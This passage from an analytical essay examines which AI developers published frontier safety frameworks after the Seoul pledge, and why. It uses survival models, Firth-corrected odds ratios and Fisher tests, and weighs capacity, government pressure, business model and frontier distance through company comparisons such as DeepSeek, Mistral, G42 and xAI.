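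Even a very small p-value wouldn't show that signing caused publication. The signatories partly selected themselves. The seven non-signatories are also all Chinese, and none of the three Chinese companies that did sign has published, so any obstacle particular to China would produce much of the same gap even if the pledge had no effect. People have also searched harder for frameworks among the signatories, because METR keeps a list of them, whereas nobody tracks Baidu or StepFun in the same way.

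The timing is somewhat better evidence than the totals that the pledge had an effect. In February and March 2025, seven of the fourteen signatories that had not yet published a framework did so, and none of the seven non-signatories without one did. A general willingness to publish could explain why a company eventually published a framework, but not why it finished one in the week of the summit. The dates still can't show whether the pledge changed anything more than when companies published.

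### What a regression would add

A regression could in principle separate these influences by comparing companies that are alike in every respect but one. The standard choice for waiting times is the model that the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972:

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βxᵢ).

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all companies share at time t, and x describes company i, for example 1 if it has signed and 0 if it hasn't. The hazard for a signatory is then exp(β) times the hazard for a similar non-signatory. Researchers can estimate β without specifying how the baseline changes over time. The model also handles censoring and late entry. Because x can change over time, Magic would count as a non-signatory in July 2024 and as a signatory from February 2025.

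A discrete-time model does much the same with one row of data for every company in every month:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α + βx,

where α can take a different value each month. This suits the frameworks better, because several companies published in the same month and some of their exact dates are uncertain.

There are too few adoptions for either model to be of much use. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for every factor in the model. The signatories account for twelve, only nine of them after Seoul, so a model could include roughly one factor. A serious comparison would need to include at least signing, money, distance from the frontier, home country and release policy.

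The bunching of dates in February 2025 adds to the problem. The Cox model relies on the order of events, comparing each adopter with the companies that had not yet published. The order that month is partly guesswork, and knowing whether Cohere or xAI published first would reveal nothing useful about either company anyway. Treating all seven as tied leaves a single comparison, between the seven companies that published around the deadline and the seven that didn't.

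The model also holds exp(β) constant over time. Signing probably mattered a great deal in the weeks before the summit and very little in August 2024, so one number for the whole period would not describe either well. Letting the effect vary would mean estimating more numbers from the same few events.

Until DeepSeek published, the model had a more basic problem. None of the seven non-signatories had published a framework, so not signing perfectly predicted not publishing. Statisticians call this separation. A larger β always fits the data slightly better, so no single value fits best. Software may then report a very large estimate with a very large margin of error, or stop without reporting one.

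### What Firth's correction can rescue

David Firth, another statistician, proposed a remedy in 1993. His method adds a penalty that pulls extreme estimates back towards zero, and it gives a finite answer even under separation. With one yes-or-no factor and one yes-or-no outcome, it amounts to adding half a company to each of the four cells in the table. Before DeepSeek published, the odds of having a framework were then 12.5 to 8.5 for signatories and 0.5 to 7.5 for the others:

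odds ratio = (12.5 / 8.5) / (0.5 / 7.5) ≈ 22.

An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 440. The estimated direction of the effect is probably right, but its size could be anything from trivial to overwhelming.

DeepSeek's publication lowered the ordinary odds ratio from infinity to 9. This one company also reduced Firth's penalised estimate by more than two thirds, to 6.4, with an interval from about 0.9 to 46. The penalised estimate still changed less than the ordinary one, which is the main reason to prefer it with so few events.

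Firth's correction can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of being Chinese, because all seven companies in the sample that did not sign are Chinese. The only comparison left is within China, where none of the three signatories and one of the seven non-signatories has published a framework. Firth's method gives an odds ratio of about 0.6 for this comparison, which would suggest that signing made publication less likely, but the half-companies it adds to the counts contribute nearly as much to that number as the one real adoption does. The method also doesn't account for the companies' reasons for signing or for documents that trackers missed.

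With so little data, the survival curve and a plain table of who published are less misleading than a regression with five factors. Case histories can add more than either, because a company's earlier answers to a government or the wording of its framework may reveal a motive that its publication date can't.

### Early and late adopters

More companies wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because the reasons for adopting something can change as it spreads. The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker showed this in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, a 1983 study of how, between 1880 and 1935, American cities adopted civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with formal procedures for hiring staff.

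Cities adopted the reform quickly where their state required it. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt early, but they stopped being predictive among later adopters. Tolbert and Zucker argued that early cities adopted the reform to deal with their own problems, while later ones adopted it because properly run cities had come to be expected to have it.

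The frameworks fit this fairly well. The first three came from companies that were building the strongest models and had specialists in dangerous capabilities. By February 2025 the adopters included NVIDIA, which had no frontier models, while Mistral, which was much closer to the frontier, had not published a framework. Distance from the frontier predicts the early adoptions well but the deadline adoptions poorly. Estimating a single β for the whole period would average the two groups and might produce a weak effect that was true of neither.

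The contents of the documents support the same conclusion. In METR's comparison, all three early frameworks have capability thresholds, but only six of the nine later ones do. A company that mainly wants to have the expected document has less reason to include the part that could block a release. But a late framework can still be substantive, as G42's high score from Stelling and colleagues shows. Their scores may even favor the early adopters slightly, since those companies had already had time to revise their first versions.

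The Paris deadline doesn't exactly match either of Tolbert and Zucker's settings. Adoption was as sudden as in the states that required reform, but no law required a framework and nobody punished the companies that missed the date. DeepSeek is even harder to place. It never accepted the deadline and published 22 months after it, but its policy has a specific rule for withholding weights, which is more than some signatories that published on time wrote. If DeepSeek had only wanted to look respectable, it could have published something much vaguer.

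## Capacity, home-state pressure and business model as rival explanations

DeepSeek's new policy fits poorly with most simple explanations of who publishes a framework. The company is Chinese, gives away its models' weights and never signed the Seoul pledge, and until 3 December 2026 no company with all three traits was known to have published one. A single case doesn't refute an explanation that is usually right, but it is a good reason to state exactly what each explanation predicts before testing it.

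### If money and expertise decide

The capacity explanation rests on how much work a framework can require. A company may have to test its models for weapons risks with biologists every few months, protect its weights from well-funded thieves and pay outside reviewers for as long as it trains models. A small company that promised all this and failed would look worse than one that had promised nothing, so small companies might sensibly wait until they have the staff. If capacity determines when companies publish, rich companies with safety specialists should publish first, and poorer ones should follow as free templates appear. A company that raises a lot of money should publish fairly soon afterwards.

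Zhipu's share listing is a small test of this. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the company raised significant capital when it went public in January 2026, despite large net losses in the first half of 2025. Eleven months after the listing, it still had no known framework.

Stelling and colleagues give another reason to doubt that resources hold companies back: they thought much higher scores were feasible "within current constraints". But they were judging companies that had already published frameworks, and a company with no safety staff might be in a different position.

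### If governments decide

Governments can withhold contracts, licences and chips, so a company has good reason to write what its government asks for and much less reason to write anything else. If home-state pressure determines what companies publish, companies from the same country should behave alike, publish around official deadlines, and cover the dangers that officials worry about.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, made a version of this argument for China. He noted that the Seoul pledge centres on red lines, whereas the Chinese commitments of December 2024 focus more on data, infrastructure and open-source models. He suggested that red lines might look too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He added that a government ministry backed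 the domestic commitments, which gave them a weight in China that a foreign pledge lacked.

Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul pledge approached Chinese companies, which he doesn't name, before the summit. So at least some of the companies that stayed out had a chance to sign.

Other work on China also suggests that officials weren't asking for frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the country as trying to make frontier AI safer through evaluations rather than heavy-handed regulation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that regulators make frameworks compulsory, which implies that they weren't already. It argues that frameworks would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of the country's existing emergency system, and mentions reports that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and hacking but kept the results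 private.

The Future of Life Institute similarly linked Western developers' fuller frameworks to approaching American and European legal deadlines. But those companies were revising documents they already had.

### If the business model decides

When a model crosses a safety threshold, a company that sells closed access can add safeguards, while one that gives away the weights may have to cancel the release. If business model explains when companies publish frameworks, those selling closed models should publish first and open-weight companies should publish late or never. Open-weight companies with plenty of other income should be less reluctant to publish, because they would lose less from a cancelled release.

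Mistral's sales pitch shows what such a company might lose. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that customers in regulated industries ask the company above all for "business continuity", because they worry that someone could cut off their access to closed models. That had just happened in June 2026, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, argued that nobody can cut off access once a model's weights are public. A framework wouldn't take away weights that customers already had, but it would let Mistral withhold the next version, which some customers might not like.

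Mistral also advertises that Large 4 will do security work that several leading closed models refuse. A strict threshold for hacking could therefore restrict a capability the company is selling. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) make the general point that strong coding ability is commercially valuable but also useful for cyberattacks, so limiting it can hurt the business.

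Wang and colleagues argue that voluntary pledges often ignore such differences. For example, all the White House signatories promised to protect model weights, including companies that largely don't develop models. The researchers recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or one layer of the supply chain. If they are right, some broken promises may simply have been a bad fit for the companies that made them.

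### Magic and Cohere against Alibaba and ByteDance

Magic published its framework in July 2024 and Cohere published its own in February 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance are among the largest technology companies in the world, and neither was known to have a framework by early December 2026. If financial resources determined which companies published first, Alibaba and ByteDance should have published before Magic and Cohere.

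A more careful version of the explanation is that companies are short of specialists, not money. This fits ByteDance, whose safety department was new in October 2026, much better than Alibaba, which had safety staff in two separate teams. Companies can also borrow specialists, as G42 did from METR and SaferAI.

The comparison is more consistent with the other two explanations. Alibaba and ByteDance are both Chinese, and Alibaba releases the weights of many of its models. But ByteDance has generally sold access to its leading models, so an aversion to thresholds on open weights poorly explains why it hasn't published a framework.

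### G42 against the Technology Innovation Institute

G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both state-backed organisations in Abu Dhabi, and both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. G42 published its framework four days before the Paris summit, while the institute was still on METR's list of companies without one in December 2025. If pressure from the home government determined whether a developer published, the two should have acted the same way.

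G42 had also released its Arabic Jais models openly, and the institute had done the same with its Falcon series. The institute had trained the larger models, so G42 had no obvious advantage in technical skill.

The best remaining explanation is pressure from a foreign government rather than the home state, since G42 needed American chips and partners. This explanation is imperfect, because the institute also relied on American technology when it trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud. But renting computers draws less scrutiny from the US government than importing thousands of restricted chips.

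### Meta against Mistral

Meta and Mistral both signed the pledge on its first day, and in February 2025 both released the weights of their leading models. Mistral never published a framework, but Meta did, a week before the summit, so releasing weights can't by itself explain why a developer published none.

Supporters of the business-model explanation can reply that Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could cancel a Llama release with little loss, whereas Mistral's customers come to it largely for open weights. This is plausible, and it also fits NVIDIA, which gives away models but earns its money from chips. IBM is a counterexample, because it gives away its Granite models and earns most of its money from software, consulting and computers, yet didn't write a framework.

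Capacity correctly predicts that Meta would publish a framework and Mistral would not, since Meta is vastly richer. But it would be odd to conclude that Mistral couldn't afford to write a nine-page framework. According to Nolan, Stock called the 10-megawatt cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4 "a fraction of what all the competitors use", so the company has less to spend on tests. That would better explain a modest framework than the lack of one.

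### OpenAI against xAI

OpenAI and xAI are both American, sell similar chatbots and programming interfaces, and signed the pledge on the same day. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. xAI published a draft nearly 14 months later and a finished version 20 months after OpenAI's.

xAI's late start explains part of the gap, since it launched its first chatbot only in November 2023. But it still took about 15 months from then to produce its draft framework, and neither government pressure nor its business model explains that delay.

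Differences in specialist staff might explain when developers published frameworks and whether they did so at all. OpenAI had a preparedness team when it wrote its first framework, while the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But companies choose how many safety staff to hire. xAI could raise billions of dollars for computers, so any lack of safety staff mostly reflects its leaders' spending priorities.

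### Hits and misses

| What happened | Capacity | Home-state pressure | Business model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic and Cohere published; Alibaba and ByteDance did not | Miss: the richer companies should have come first | Hit, if Beijing disliked red lines | Partial hit: fits Alibaba but not ByteDance |
| G42 published; the Technology Innovation Institute did not | Miss: both had state backing | Miss: same home government | Partial hit: G42 had commercial partners to reassure |
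| Meta published; Mistral did not | Hit: Meta is far richer | Miss: neither government was demanding publication | Miss, unless other income is what matters |
| OpenAI published about 14 months before xAI | Partial hit: OpenAI had more safety specialists | Miss: same home government | Miss: similar products |

None of the three explanations fits these cases well. These are hard cases, however, and an explanation can fail on them while still being right about most companies. It is also too easy to adjust an explanation to fit a case it got wrong. "Other income" was a reasonable answer to the Meta case, but the proper test is IBM, which the idea was not adjusted to fit.

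### Counting the twenty signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, while twelve of the seventeen others have. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of 0.049, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in twenty if nationality were unrelated to publishing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had already noted that no Chinese signatory had kept its Seoul commitments, though it called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

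The result depends on how a framework is defined. Under the strict definition, nine of the seventeen other companies count as adopters, and p rises to 0.22.

Outside China, nationality predicts much less. Nine of the eleven American signatories published, as did three of the six from elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute didn't. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had two signatories, only one of which published.

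Grouping the signatories by release strategy gives a smaller p-value. Eight mainly release open weights: Meta, NVIDIA, Mistral, IBM, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Of these, only Meta and NVIDIA published a framework, compared with ten of the other twelve companies (p = 0.019). Without the three Chinese companies, the comparison is two of five against ten of twelve (p = 0.12).

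Several of these labels are debatable. NVIDIA and IBM give away models but earn their money elsewhere. Cohere has released the weights of several models for research while charging businesses to use them.

| Coding | Open-weight v. others, all twenty | p | Open-weight v. others, without China | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 of 8 v. 10 of 12 | 0.019 | 2 of 5 v. 10 of 12 | 0.12 |
| NVIDIA is not an open-weight company | 1 of 7 v. 11 of 13 | 0.004 | 1 of 4 v. 11 of 13 | 0.053 |
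| IBM is not an open-weight company | 2 of 7 v. 10 of 13 | 0.062 | 2 of 4 v. 10 of 13 | 0.54 |
| Cohere is an open-weight company | 3 of 9 v. 9 of 11 | 0.065 | 3 of 6 v. 9 of 11 | 0.28 |
| Both changes, for IBM and Cohere | 3 of 8 v. 9 of 12 | 0.17 | 3 of 5 v. 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Reclassifying NVIDIA alone gives a p-value of 0.004, while reclassifying IBM and Cohere gives 0.17, so a researcher could defend a choice that favours either conclusion. But if NVIDIA is moved because it relies on other income, consistency requires moving IBM too. With both moved, the count is one of six against eleven of fourteen, and p is 0.018, almost unchanged from the original classification.

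Open-weight companies publish less often under every one of these codings, so the direction is fairly safe. The strength of the evidence is not. Anyone who tests five unrelated explanations on the same twenty companies also has about a 23% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

### Why country and release strategy can't be separated

Sorting the signatories by both factors at once shows the problem.

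| | Mainly open-weight | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0 of 3 published | No companies |
| Not Chinese | 2 of 5 published | 10 of 12 published |

To isolate the effect of being Chinese, a researcher would want to compare Chinese and foreign companies that keep their models closed, but no Chinese signatory fits that description. Zhipu comes closest, because its strongest model was still closed when the Paris deadline passed, but one company would not be enough to support a conclusion. Among open-weight companies, none of the three Chinese ones published a framework, compared with two of the five foreign ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.46).

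More signatories might not fix this, because the two factors also influence each other. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, conclude that government support played a substantial role in the success of China's open-weight models but was not the only cause. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, puts more weight on commercial reasons. Open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, which helps them find investors and staff. Chip shortages also make it hard for these companies to serve many users while training the next model, so it helps if other people run the models.

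If Beijing's encouragement leads a company to release its weights, and the open release makes a framework unattractive, then the government has caused the missing framework through the business model. Holding release strategy constant would remove this effect from an analysis and make it look as if the government hardly mattered. Chip shortages could mislead an analysis in another way, because they may both push companies towards open weights and leave them less computing power for safety tests.

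Companies outside the pledge provide a little evidence on whether open weights explain the missing frameworks. Webster describes how Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its own interface in 2026, probably to win cloud customers, and then returned to releasing its top weights with Qwen 3.8. If open weights were the only obstacle, the closed period would have been a natural time to publish a framework, but Alibaba isn't known to have done so. That period was short, however, and the company may always have meant to return to open weights. ByteDance is better evidence that something about China matters apart from open weights.

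### Distance from the frontier

The most defensible reason for a developer to have no framework is that its models are far behind the best ones. If capability explains when developers publish, the leaders should publish first and other companies should follow as they catch up.

The capacity explanation fits the first three adopters but not many of the later ones. Five of the twelve adopters (Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA) published frameworks without having one of the world's strongest models.

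Webster reports an argument from Chinese experts that would make distance behind the American frontier matter more in China. If AI systems turn out to be dangerous in unexpected ways, the Americans should encounter the danger first, and Chinese officials may think they will then have time to block a release. Officials who believe this have little reason to demand frameworks in advance. The argument weakens as the gap narrows. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Zhipu said in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Zhipu staged the release of the weights but published no framework.

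DeepSeek's policy better fits the idea that developers publish when they get close to the frontier, because its strictest tier is for models that match or exceed the frontier. But DeepSeek had nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests in January 2025, so if closeness alone had determined the timing, the policy should have appeared almost two years earlier.

### Having made a public promise

Signing a pledge might push a company to publish, because critics can then quote the pledge. The best evidence for this is that publication dates cluster around the Paris summit. But eight signatories missed the deadline or produced something else, and suffered little for it.

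The wording of a commitment may matter as much as whether a company made one. The Chinese commitments that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance signed in December 2024 didn't call for thresholds, so the companies could keep them without a framework. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek was missing from the second round in July 2025, so even its domestic commitments are a poor guide to what it did in 2026.

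Companies may also be more likely to keep their promises when they watch each other. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored highest on the White House commitments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon). All six also have frameworks, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories (p = 0.04). Members share methods and would find it embarrassing to be the only one without a framework. But they are also rich, American and mostly near the frontier, and companies that already cared about safety were more likely to join, so we can't tell from the count which of these explains the difference.

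### A combined explanation

The explanations are compatible. Outside pressure may determine when a company publishes, and the company's business model may determine how much it would lose by publishing. Capacity would then rarely matter, because almost any developer that can train a large model can also afford to produce a short document.

On this account, a company publishes once the pressure on it outweighs the burden of publishing. When pressure rises suddenly, as it did before the Paris summit, companies with a light burden should publish together while those with a heavy one hold out. Fifteen signatories, counting Inflection, had yet to publish at the start of February 2025. Five of the seven that didn't mainly release open weights published around the deadline, compared with two of the eight that did. This fits the account, but with so few companies the difference could be due to chance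 (p ≈ 0.13).

This explanation also fits G42, which had an unusual need to reassure Americans, and Meta and NVIDIA, which could afford to cancel an open release. It also explains why no company is known to have published its first framework because of the European and American laws, which put the most pressure on companies that had already published.

### Where the combination fails

Five of the twelve signatories with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver) published long before the Paris deadline. Their leaders' beliefs or the hope of attracting customers and investors must have been part of the reason. If those motives counted as "pressure", the word would cover every reason a company might have for publishing.

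Mistral is a more serious problem for the business-model explanation, because a company can choose how much its framework restricts it. Cohere and NVIDIA wrote frameworks without capability thresholds, and Meta's original "uniquely enable" test left plenty of room for open releases. Mistral could have published something similar in time for a summit in its own city, with almost no effect on its business. If it refused even an undemanding framework, the restrictions imposed by thresholds can't be the whole reason. Its leaders' open scepticism about frontier risk is probably a better explanation, and it is distinct from capacity, home-state pressure and business model.

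IBM and Samsung don't fit these explanations well either. Both had money, didn't depend on giving away a frontier model, and felt enough pressure to write something, but neither wrote a framework. They may have thought they had no dangerous models to write about, in which case distance from the frontier would have mattered more than cost.

Capacity may also matter more than the combined explanation suggests once a company has to do what it promised. xAI published a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version, and most of the small developers postponed their expensive tests. A count of publication dates treats companies that can carry out their frameworks the same as those that can only write them, so it makes capacity look unimportant.

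DeepSeek is the clearest counterexample to the combined explanation. It gives away its weights, so a framework should be a heavy burden, and it faced no known deadline. Yet its policy would stop it from releasing a model if the remaining risk was unacceptable. The combined explanation can account for this only if DeepSeek faced pressure that outsiders couldn't see. There is some evidence of such pressure, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had raised the risks of losing control of AI and of AI's use in biology, both of which DeepSeek's policy covers. But Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot have the same regulator, and none of them is known to have published a framework.
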